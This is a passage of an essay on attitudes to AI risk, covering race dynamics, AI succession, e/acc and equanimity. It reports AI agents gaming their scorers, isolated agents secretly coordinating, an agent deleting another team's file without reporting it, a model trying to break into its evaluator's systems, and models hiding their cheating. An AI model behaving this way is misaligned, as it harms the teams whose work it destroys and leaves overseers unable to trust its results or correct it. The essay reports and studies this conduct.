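Recent experience is a reason not to wait for an accident to make AI companies stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages before and during July's attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. OpenAI had released a newer model by November. Nobody died in the attack, and a deadlier accident might have had more effect, but AI companies didn't stop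 after this one.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. This is a good reason to prefer work that would prevent a catastrophe over work that mainly makes a product easier to sell, but it isn't a reason to relax. If the climber really is certain to fall, the best thing to do is talk her down, and the philosophers mention comparable policies for AI, including bans on some research and restrictions on hardware.

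### "Someone will build it anyway"

Persuading one AI developer to stop is no use if another immediately takes its place. Cowen argues that if Americans wait, they will get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that international cooperation is not a real option when countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Engineers can make a similar argument about their own jobs, that if they don't build the technology, somebody else will.

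This is often a reasonable belief, but it is not like a belief about the weather, because it helps to make itself true. Suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to race to build superintelligence or to wait until it is safer. The numbers are invented, and each shows how good the result is for your country:

| | The other country waits | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 10 | 0 |
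| You race | 6 | 4 |

Both countries do best if both wait, but a country that waits alone gets the worst result. If b is the probability that the other country races, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − b) and racing is worth 6 × (1 − b) + 4b, so waiting is better only if b is below 50%. If each government thinks the other will probably race, both will race, and each will get 4 instead of 10. Their predictions about each other will have come true because they acted on them. Pinker's worry that talk of doom makes people give up is about a similar self-fulfilling belief.

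Trust wouldn't be enough if racing against a country that waits were worth 12 instead of 6, because racing would be better whatever the other side did. The countries would have to change the payoffs. A penalty that took 3 points off racing would make waiting the better choice again for a country that thought the other was more likely than not to wait.

The danger of racing also changes the payoffs. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that racing kills everyone, an outcome worth 0. Winning the race is then worth 0.8 × 12, or 9.6, which is less than the 10 from waiting together. But waiting is the better choice for a country only if it is at least about 89% sure that the other is waiting too, which is why inspections matter so much. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built a huge biological weapons program. Later nuclear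 treaties let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and both countries destroyed thousands of weapons.

Axios described companies that want a pause as long as their competitors also pause. Their situation is closer to the first table than to a race that nobody could stop, even though Cowen may be right that governments will not reach an agreement on AI. A race needs at least two competitors who decide to run, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle.

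Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence, it still matters who builds it, when, and how well they have tested it. In Bostrom's models, a delay of a few years can save a great many lives, even though the system always arrives. An engineer who expects the company to replace her if she quits should compare herself with her likely replacement. If she would push harder for safety tests, she may do more good by staying. If both would do the work the same way, her job gives her little influence over the risk, and she might have more elsewhere.

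### Do developers' choices make a difference?

All of this would be beside the point if AI systems turned out the same way whatever their makers did. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, suggests that current systems do not. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, which Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, with these results among others:

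| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. The two Google models differ greatly from each other, so the company that makes a model doesn't alone determine how often it cheats.

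The gap might still reflect how capable the models are rather than their developers' choices. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for a link between capability and cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found no clear trend. It concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects how much it cheats. However, every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

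These tests can only count the cheating that testers detect. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot. A superintelligence that hid all its cheating would score the same as one that never cheated, so even a score of 0% would not show that anyone could steer it.

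An AI agent's good behavior may also depend on how the agents around it behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat was accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A developer who has trained a model to behave well by itself can't assume that thousands of copies will behave well together.

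There is good evidence that people can influence today's systems, but only weak evidence that they could influence a superintelligence. The break-even rule doesn't require certainty that they could. Suppose there is a 1% chance that today's safety methods will carry over to superintelligence, and that if they do, they will cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The expected reduction is then 0.1 percentage points, the same figure as in Gowers's example.

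## Would a future inherited by AI systems be a reason for calm?

Someone could accept that people can influence what advanced AI becomes and still see nothing terrible in letting it take our place. *AI succession* is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings that shape the future. People who welcome it think humanity can have worthy non-human heirs.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to outgrow their makers and hoped people would take pride in them as descendants. He also thought competition would push both human and machine minds toward whatever form worked best, so minds like ours would not last long in any case.

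James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the idea that the Earth and its living things form a self-regulating system, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that electronic beings would succeed humans as the ones who understand the universe. He didn't find this sad. But he also expected these beings to keep other living things around at first, because they would need a cool planet too. So part of his calm came from expecting people to survive.

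Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last step doesn't always hold, since the cleverest people don't run most governments, although humans do have far more power than other apes. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible, and Sutton himself said it could turn out well or badly.

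In 2015 Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. But in October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system and then has nothing left to do. Musk didn't say that humans have to disappear, but according to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species, and Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

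Others are more explicit. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor". Its organizer, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and suggested that humanity might not be the best torch to carry it. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed with him. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people believe AI should supplant us, but that those who do hold very influential positions. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

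Some people expect succession without welcoming it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who thinks a superintelligence will permanently rule humanity. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he feared even more that everyone might die. His calm comes from thinking that nobody can stop the superintelligence, so it gives no reason to welcome the successors.

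To conclude that human extinction need not be a tragedy, you have to believe that AI successors would have valuable experiences or achievements, that they would carry on something people care about, and that the change would not wrong the people they replace.

### Which successors would be worth having?

Alexander describes two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the first, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The AIs have political squabbles, build monuments to the great robots of the past, and make art, though it may be as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In the second, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. This AI isn't conscious, and it studies physics only to make better paperclip machines.

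AI inherits the galaxy in both stories, so approving of succession in general means approving of the one that ends in paperclips too. Alexander thinks the most likely outcome lies somewhere in between, and that whether it would be a catastrophe depends on the details. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete us will also be conscious, but perhaps only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness, and the AIs that outcompete us won't have it. Art may also depend on accidents of human evolution. Music, for example, might be a by-product of how our brains work, and an AI trained ruthlessly for one goal might have no use for it.

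One forum writer tried to estimate the odds that AI successors would have the qualities we value:

| Quality | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them | 90% |
| They care about each other | 99% |
| They get bored with repetition | 90% |
| They don't just tamper with their own reward signal | 80% |
| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 90% |

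Multiplying these gives 46%, which the writer lowered to about a third to allow for qualities missing from the list. The writer then multiplied the six chances of failure and got a four in ten million chance of a future with nothing of value.

That last figure is far too low because it treats any one of the qualities as enough to give the future some value. If a future needs all six to be worth much, the same estimates imply a 54% chance that it is worth little. Multiplying the estimates is also valid only if the qualities are independent. And an AI could be conscious, sociable and eager to learn but still want only to make paperclips.

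Even the writer's odds don't support indifference. The writer guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that the successors are worth having, and that their future would then be 70% as valuable as ours. If we assume it would otherwise be worth nothing, the successors would preserve an average of 0.7 ÷ 3, or about 23%, of the value of the future. On the impersonal view, a 10% risk that AI replaces humanity would then be about as bad as a 7.7% risk of losing everything. On the person-affecting view, the successors don't reduce the loss at all, because they don't exist yet.

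The forum writer used the idea of worthy successors to argue against a 30-year pause in AI development. The writer guessed that a pause would have a 15% chance of leading to a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilization, while going ahead would have a 10% chance of producing murderous successors. But with those figures, going ahead would be the smaller risk even if the successors were worthless. The comparison also leaves out the chance of a nuclear war if development continues.

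### What would they carry on?

An AI company researcher at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving. He reasoned that because companies train their systems on human writing, the human spirit would live on in those systems.

But the paperclip maximizer in Alexander's second story could have read every book ever written. A system can learn how people think from human writing without caring about anything they cared about, just as a con man can study his victims closely.

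Sutton told Patel that it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He suggested treating AI as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone agrees on. Patel said that there probably aren't, but that this doesn't stop people from teaching their children to be honest. Patel is right that kinship isn't enough, because calling a system our child doesn't change what it will do.

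Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who want to leave biology behind want posthumans who are transformed versions of us, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. That would preserve more of what people care about, but Alexander doubts it will happen by default. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time people can merge with AI, AI alone will already be better than the combination.

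In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes it as a basic principle that we should give a future moral weight only if we find it recognizably human, so he would reject even a flourishing successor if it were alien enough. This seems too strict. If the beings in Alexander's first story fell in love and grieved for their dead, their lives would matter even if we couldn't follow their politics. Vox's reporter makes a more modest point, that value is always value to someone and humans are valuable to humans. This explains why people needn't agree to die for an AI's happiness, though it doesn't make that happiness worthless.

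### Would it wrong the people they replace?

Alexander would still have a doubt even if the successors were conscious individuals who loved philosophy. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams. He expects that even Larry Page would want us to stop them if we could, with a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander doesn't think wanting to stop them is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonists. He adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think.

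In the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts, Sutton said that human extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". But he also told Patel that change should be voluntary, and called this a very important point. By that standard, he would have to oppose any succession that began with a massacre, because the victims would not have agreed to it.

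According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued at a 2023 conference in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that we might regard some of them as citizens. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the more troubling possibility that, if moral standing depends on the capacity to feel, the interests of AI systems might one day outweigh those of humans.

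If that happened, people might owe AI systems a great deal. But that wouldn't mean anyone should create them in order to hand the world over to them, and citizens don't have a right to kill other citizens.

People who look forward to AI successors have an especially strong reason to be careful. Their argument works only on the impersonal view, and on that view Bostrom found that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A bad successor might hold the galaxy permanently and prevent a better one from arising. Alexander concludes that the kind of AI he would trust with the future won't appear by default, and that people should work on making it.

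*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, from October 2025, predicts that ideologies that welcome AI systems as humanity's successors will spread because AI risk is painful to think about and these ideologies make it seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. A comforting belief can still be true, but this one deserves as much scrutiny as alarming ones.

### Does thermodynamics favor growing intelligence?

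*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts online as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency.
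3. The universe therefore favors ever larger and smarter civilizations.
4. We should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up, with no particular allegiance to biological life.

The first step relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who studies matter that an outside source of energy keeps pushing, as sunlight pushes the chemistry of the Earth. England built on a known result about how likely a process is to run backward. If the process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

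probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

where k is the constant in Boltzmann's formula. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, it might give up one joule of heat to the table. At room temperature, the odds against the ball spontaneously taking that heat back and retracing its path are about e^(2.5 × 10^20) to 1. In the same way, matter that dissipates a lot of energy as it changes shape is very unlikely to change back. England's hypothesis, *dissipative adaptation*, is that such matter therefore drifts toward arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy that drives it.

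England's work is more cautious than Verdon's summary of it. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the paper Verdon's argument draws on, offers only a "plausibility argument" for the general case. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) adds that a process that absorbs energy is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different process from the same starting point.

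*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post, finds no mistakes in England's derivation but rejects e/acc's use of it. The theory requires an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe doesn't have one. The theory also doesn't predict much about planets. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy, yet nothing lives there. Life also isn't an especially good way to produce entropy, since throwing bacteria's food into a black hole would produce far more than letting the bacteria eat it.

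Even if physics did favor intelligence, that would show only what tends to happen, and what tends to happen can be bad. For most of history a large share of children died young, but that is no reason to withhold vaccines. A commenter on Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should fertilize the soil. Also, if the tendency toward intelligence were as irresistible as gravity, nobody would need to help it along.

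Heat death makes entropy an even worse guide to what is good. Let S₀ be the entropy of our part of the universe now, and S_max its entropy at heat death, when it can rise no further. The total increase is

S_max − S₀

no matter who causes it or how quickly. With constant dark energy, S_max depends on how dense the dark energy is, which no civilization can change as far as anyone knows. A civilization that uses up its energy ten times as fast just gets to the same total sooner. If producing entropy were the goal, a galaxy of happy people, a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy where nothing ever lived would all be equally successful in the end.

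Verdon could reply that he cares about intelligence, not entropy, and his notes do refer to converting energy into "utility". He would then need a separate argument that more intelligence is always better, and entropy would be an unwanted by-product of producing it. The forum post compares judging a civilization by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by how much excrement it turns into.

A civilization that wanted to do as much thinking as possible might even save its energy, because by Dyson's reasoning it could get more thinking out of each joule once the universe had cooled. At 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, a joule could erase more than 10^30 times as many bits as at today's 2.7 degrees. Physicists dispute whether waiting would bring such a gain, but thermodynamics gives no general reason to hurry.

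### Could a superintelligence escape the end of the universe?

Some people hope instead that a superintelligence could stop the universe from running down. In Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question*, people ask a series of increasingly powerful computers whether entropy can be reversed. Each answers that it doesn't have enough data. The last computer works out the answer only after the stars have gone out and humanity has merged with it, and then it restarts the universe.

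Nobody knows how to do this. A superintelligence might discover physics that people have missed, but it couldn't break laws that turn out to be true.

The possibility of escaping or postponing the end of the universe still matters to anyone who argues that the universe will end anyway, because it adds to the years that an early extinction would take away. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a well-designed superintelligence could make the future a thousand times as long. The expected length of the future is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times as long as it would otherwise be, so a catastrophe in the next decade would destroy about 11 times as much.

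These numbers are invented, so relying on them heavily would be unwise. If the future could be infinite, even a tiny chance of reaching it would have infinite expected value, and we could no longer use the calculation to tell a good plan from a bad one. But the hope of escaping heat death raises the stakes of getting superintelligence right, because a paperclip maximizer that escaped would go on making paperclips. It isn't a reason to hurry, though, since there will be plenty of time to look for an escape before the stars burn out.

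## Can someone stay calm about AI risk and still act on it?

A person can want to stay calm about AI risk while believing that AI might kill everyone, that this would be a terrible loss, and that people can still reduce the danger. She only needs to think that distress does more harm than good, and she can think that without accepting any argument for indifference.

It is easiest to believe that someone can stay calm about AI risk and still act on it if she has an ordinary job and no special influence over AI. On most days there is nothing useful she can do about the risk. If she worries for an hour a day, she spends about 23 waking days a year on it, and AI is no safer as a result. An hour a week spent writing to politicians or helping a campaign would take a seventh of the time and might help.

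Distress can also hinder people who work on AI risk. In the online discussion of Boaz Barak's essay *You will be OK*, one reader thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, but said that feeling this deeply was "very counterproductive" to reducing the risk. Fear can help someone escape a burning building, but the danger from AI may last for years, and few people can think clearly while frightened for that long.

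### What is in our power

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus began his handbook by distinguishing what is in our power from what is not. In Elizabeth Carter's 1758 translation, *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, the things in our power are opinion, pursuit, desire, aversion and "whatever are our own actions", and the things outside it are body, property, reputation and command. In *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*, an edited version of the same translation, he advises us to be ready to say that anything outside our control is nothing to us.

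The Stoics counted our own actions among the things in our power, so their view doesn't recommend indifference to AI risk, even though no single person controls whether humanity survives. These actions include voting, reporting a dangerous test result and refusing to release an untested system. A Stoic engineer could accept that the fate of the world was not up to her, but she would still be responsible for whether she ran the tests.

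The Stoics also thought some things outside our control were worth having. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that virtue is enough for happiness, but that people can reasonably prefer health to sickness and wealth to poverty. By the same reasoning, a Stoic can prefer that humanity survives. The Stoic Chrysippus answered the Idle Argument by defending the decision to call a doctor, and the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius spent much of his reign commanding armies.

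Epictetus's division is too sharp for most practical problems, because people can influence many things they don't fully control. Cicero reports a more helpful Stoic comparison, in which an archer's task is to do everything he can to aim straight, whether or not the arrow hits. To aim well he has to look at the target, and someone trying to reduce AI risk likewise has to think about which actions would change the odds.

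Some of the handbook is harder to accept. Epictetus tells parents kissing a child to remind themselves that the child is human, so that they will not be disturbed if the child dies. Few parents would want to be that calm, and they can avoid dreading a loss every day without training themselves not to grieve when it comes.

### The near enemy of equanimity

In Buddhism, equanimity is one of four ideal attitudes toward other beings, along with loving-kindness, compassion and gladness at other people's happiness. *The Divine Abidings*, a chapter of a fifth-century manual by the monk Buddhaghosa, explains that each attitude has a far enemy, which is plainly opposed to it, and a near enemy, which is easy to mistake for it. The far enemies of equanimity are greed and resentment. Its near enemy is the "equanimity of unknowing", which belongs to a person who is "unperceiving of danger".

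Someone who is relaxed about AI because they have never looked into it has this second kind of calm. It may feel the same as genuine calm, but they would probably lose it if they spent an afternoon reading about the evidence.

In *The Four Sublime States*, Nyanaponika Thera similarly says that equanimity has to rest on "vigilant presence of mind, not on indifferent dullness". He adds that compassion keeps equanimity from becoming cold and selfish, and moves people to enter "the battle of the world" again and again.

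Buddhaghosa's chapter supports action less obviously. He says that all four attitudes begin with a desire to act, but equanimity comes last, when "there is nothing to be done" and the meditator becomes an onlooker. He compares the meditator to a mother with four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the invalid to recover and the young man to enjoy his youth, but she doesn't worry about the fourth, who is busy with his own affairs. If AI is dangerous, humanity is like the invalid, toward whom the mother feels compassion.

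Both writers also base equanimity partly on *kamma*, the doctrine that what happens to people results from their own deeds in this life or earlier ones. Readers who don't believe this will need another basis for their calm. It would also be cruel to say that children killed by an AI that other people built died because of their own deeds.

The near enemy can appear even when someone is trying to avoid it. *AI Apocalypse and the Buddha*, written by a non-Buddhist who had read a frightening forecast about AI, calls hope "the greatest enemy" because it makes the prospect of doom painful. The essay explicitly says it is not a call to inaction, and that readers should do safety research or work on policy if the moment calls for it. But it also suggests accepting AI's superiority from the outset, and approvingly quotes a spiritual author who says that, to an awakened mind, the end of the world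 is no more momentous than a twig snapping.

Calm becomes indifference when someone considers extinction and a broken twig equally important, because they then have no reason to do safety research instead of anything else. One reader called the essay "extraordinarily bad advice for the current moment in history", arguing that hope produces progress. The writer replied that the most spiritually advanced people they had met had no such worries and worked harder than anyone.

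People can work hard without expecting to succeed. A hospice nurse works hard to make her patients comfortable even though she expects them to die. But she does want them to be comfortable, and accepting the twig comparison would take away that preference.

### Advice from people who expect the worst

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value unless people solve some extremely hard problems first. He still writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that "Normal Life is Worth Living", and advises people to save money, have children if they want them and avoid debts they couldn't repay if the world survives. He recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long.

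Simple arithmetic supports saving despite the risk. If $1,000 grows at 5% a year above inflation, it will be worth about $4,320 in 30 years. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it lowers the expected amount to about $3,890. Even a 50% chance leaves about $2,160, more than twice the original sum. AI could change the value of savings in other ways, but Mowshowitz points out that starting with capital would be very important in some strange futures.

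Mowshowitz also considers whether to forget about the problem and have a good time, which is close to the advice to enjoy the ride. He thinks this works for a day, a week or perhaps a year, but then "rings hollow" and leaves the person full of dread. He would have a few important experiences sooner and otherwise keep living normally. He admits that people differ, but he gives a good reason to doubt that forgetting about the problem would keep someone calm.

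He is equally wary of frantic action. He says most people who go into AI to help end up working mainly on making it more capable, which he thinks increases the danger. He has also seen people make drastic decisions because everyone around them seemed sure the end was close.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic still. On April Fools' Day in 2022 he proposed that humanity should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes most of the post to be serious. Yudkowsky had noted that doubling humanity's chances might only take them "from 0% to 0%", which is not very motivating. So he measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the log odds are

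log₂[p/(1 − p)]

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one point, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06. People who think the odds are terrible can therefore see their progress.

The scale is better for morale than for choosing between projects. Both of those improvements would save 80 million lives in expectation. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million would also add a point but save only 8,000.

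Ladish finds the idea of dignity depressing because it makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing works out which cards could still save the game, then plays in a way that would win if one of them turned up. Ladish thinks he and Yudkowsky have the same strategy and differ only in mood. If he is right, people can choose whichever attitude keeps them going without changing their plans.

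Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 because Raymond Arnold, a fellow member of the forum LessWrong, asked him how he copes with the end of the world. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* gives three answers. As an author, he finds the character who goes mad in the face of doom a boring cliché. He remembers that the end of the world is not about him. And he has simply decided to stay sane, which he does partly by keeping any plan to break down out of the mental script that guides his behavior. He insists that this decision is not a prediction that he will stay sane, because he doesn't let a belief's usefulness affect whether he holds it. He doubts that these methods will work for anyone else, and recommends medication for people whose trouble comes from brain chemistry.

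One reader objected that people may not know what a sane response would be, especially if their lives had meaning because they expected the world to outlast them. Yudkowsky's methods, which don't provide that meaning, are mainly ways to avoid making a bad situation worse. He is suspicious of going further and trying to achieve "Buddhist indifference to bad things".

Another writer, on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses meditation to be at peace with the prospect of doom. He stops struggling against the feeling but doesn't change his reasoning about what to do. He points out that people enjoy video games they are bound to lose eventually, and still try hard to last as long as they can.

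A reader answered that "righteous fury" can be healthy too. He wanted to protect his children, and he thought moral outrage might be needed to make dangerous technologies unacceptable. He also suspected that most people don't believe someone who says calmly that everyone might die. The writer replied that he tends to distrust people who argue angrily, and that a furious crowd who didn't understand the arguments might discredit those arguments. The reader granted that outrage encourages bias and can lead to violence. Fury may help bring people to a protest, but it is a poor state for judging whether an AI system has passed a safety test. It is at least hard to reconcile with fatalism, since people don't usually get angry at a company for doing something it couldn't have avoided.

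### Is it honest to say "You will be OK"?

Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote his essay for young people who were frightened about AI. He advises that if there is a probability X of doom that you can't control, it is best to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians lived through the Cold War this way. Drivers do something similar when they put on a seat belt and stop thinking about crashes. He adds that governments and companies, including OpenAI, should prepare for the worst.

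Many readers liked the advice but objected to the title. They said that "You will be OK" is a prediction, while most of the essay is about how to live. One suggested "act like you will be OK". On 1 January 2026 Barak added a note saying that he thought a good outcome was most likely, but that he also meant the phrase as a working hypothesis for daily life. He kept the short title, though he conceded that a longer one would have been more accurate.

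The critics were right about this. A working hypothesis can be useful even if it turns out to be false, but a frightened 20-year-old who reads the title will take it as a promise. It also isn't enough to justify relaxing that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. As one reader pointed out, people avoid smoking even though most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Barak replied that he had covered such cases by recommending sensible precautions. His advice therefore depends much more on how much a person can do about the danger than on the size of X.

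Other readers were worried about their careers as well as extinction. One who felt adrift compared Barak, a Harvard professor with a well-paid job in AI, to someone on a hill who sees a tsunami approaching and tells the people on the beach that they will be fine. Barak answered that nobody is on a hill when it comes to extinction, and that he was standing on a two-inch mound of sand. That is a good reply about extinction, but he acknowledged that he would be much more secure than his readers if AI took their jobs.

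A reader who had worked with hospice patients said the calmest were usually those who had most fully accepted what was coming, and that doctors should tell patients both the good and the bad. Barak thought the comparison was very far off because he considers humanity's prospects much better than a dying patient's. But patients with good prospects also deserve to hear the risks, and they will have more reason to trust a doctor's reassurance if the doctor has mentioned those risks.

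### Fear, hope and action

Psychologists have tested whether frightening people gets them to act, mostly with warnings about health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 groups totaling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means about 61% of people who saw the message would score above the average for those who didn't. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

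Peters, Ruiter and Kok were more skeptical in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They reviewed only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it, and that measured what people did. A greater threat changed behavior only when this confidence was high.

These findings are evidence against the view that warnings about AI can only paralyze people. But smokers can quit and sunbathers can use sunscreen, whereas nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence by acting alone. Climate change is a closer comparison because addressing it also requires many people to act together.

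In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money to plant real trees, and several reduced it. Fear may therefore be better at getting people to talk about a danger than to work on it, although one brief message is a weak test of what years of concern would do.

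Long-term worry seems to be unpleasant but not paralyzing. Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries for *Climate Anxiety, Wellbeing and Pro-Environmental Action* (2022). More anxious people had worse mental well-being in 31 countries, but they also did more for the environment in 24 and were more likely to be activists in 12. This is a reason to doubt the impression, from the discussion of Barak's essay, that the gloomiest climate campaigners achieve less. But the survey can't show whether anxiety leads to action or activists become anxious because of what they learn.

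There is less evidence about AI. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but not less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether it would last, disturb people's sleep or lead them to act.

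Overall, the research only modestly supports the idea that calm people do more. The evidence is better for telling worried people what they can do, though this is harder with AI than with smoking.

### Choosing a belief to suit your character

People can choose, to some extent, how they react to a danger, but it is a mistake to choose beliefs about the danger in the same way, as Andy Masley (2026) warned in October in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options from a buffet*. Masley is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life enormously better. He noticed that he was drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival, because it suited "the type of guy" he wanted to be. Walking past his local bookstore in Washington, he felt that such a normal place somehow protected him from anything as abstract as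 AI risk.

Masley decided this was not an adult way to think about the next ten years. He wrote that the same impulses would have led him to play down the World Wars before they happened.

He had done better as a teacher, when his level of alarm depended on the evidence. When someone anonymously threatened to attack his school, he went to work anyway, because such threats are usually false and he judged the drive more dangerous than the school. A week and a half before COVID closed the school, while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea, he told his students to start taking their belongings home every day.

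The warning applies to pessimists too. Someone who enjoys feeling like the only person brave enough to face the truth has a reason unrelated to AI for believing in doom. Yudkowsky uses his taste as an author to choose how to behave, but he insists on keeping it out of questions of fact, so he isn't making the same mistake, though it may look like he is.

### Passengers and drivers

The effect of staying calm also depends on who is calm. If a retired teacher accepts that AI might kill everyone, the risk barely changes. She may be more pleasant to be around, and she can get on with ordinary life, as C. S. Lewis hoped people would under the threat of the atomic bomb. Her calm would affect others more if millions of voters shared it and stopped asking their governments to act.

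It is different when the head of an AI company, such as Musk, says he is reconciled to a bad outcome. Passengers do not want a pilot who has come to terms with crashing, though they do want one who stays calm in an emergency, because a calm pilot flies better.

Suppose a final round of tests would take a month and lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. A developer who is calm but still cares about the outcome can see that the tests are worth the delay. A developer who has made peace with extinction may notice only that the delay will let a competitor get ahead.

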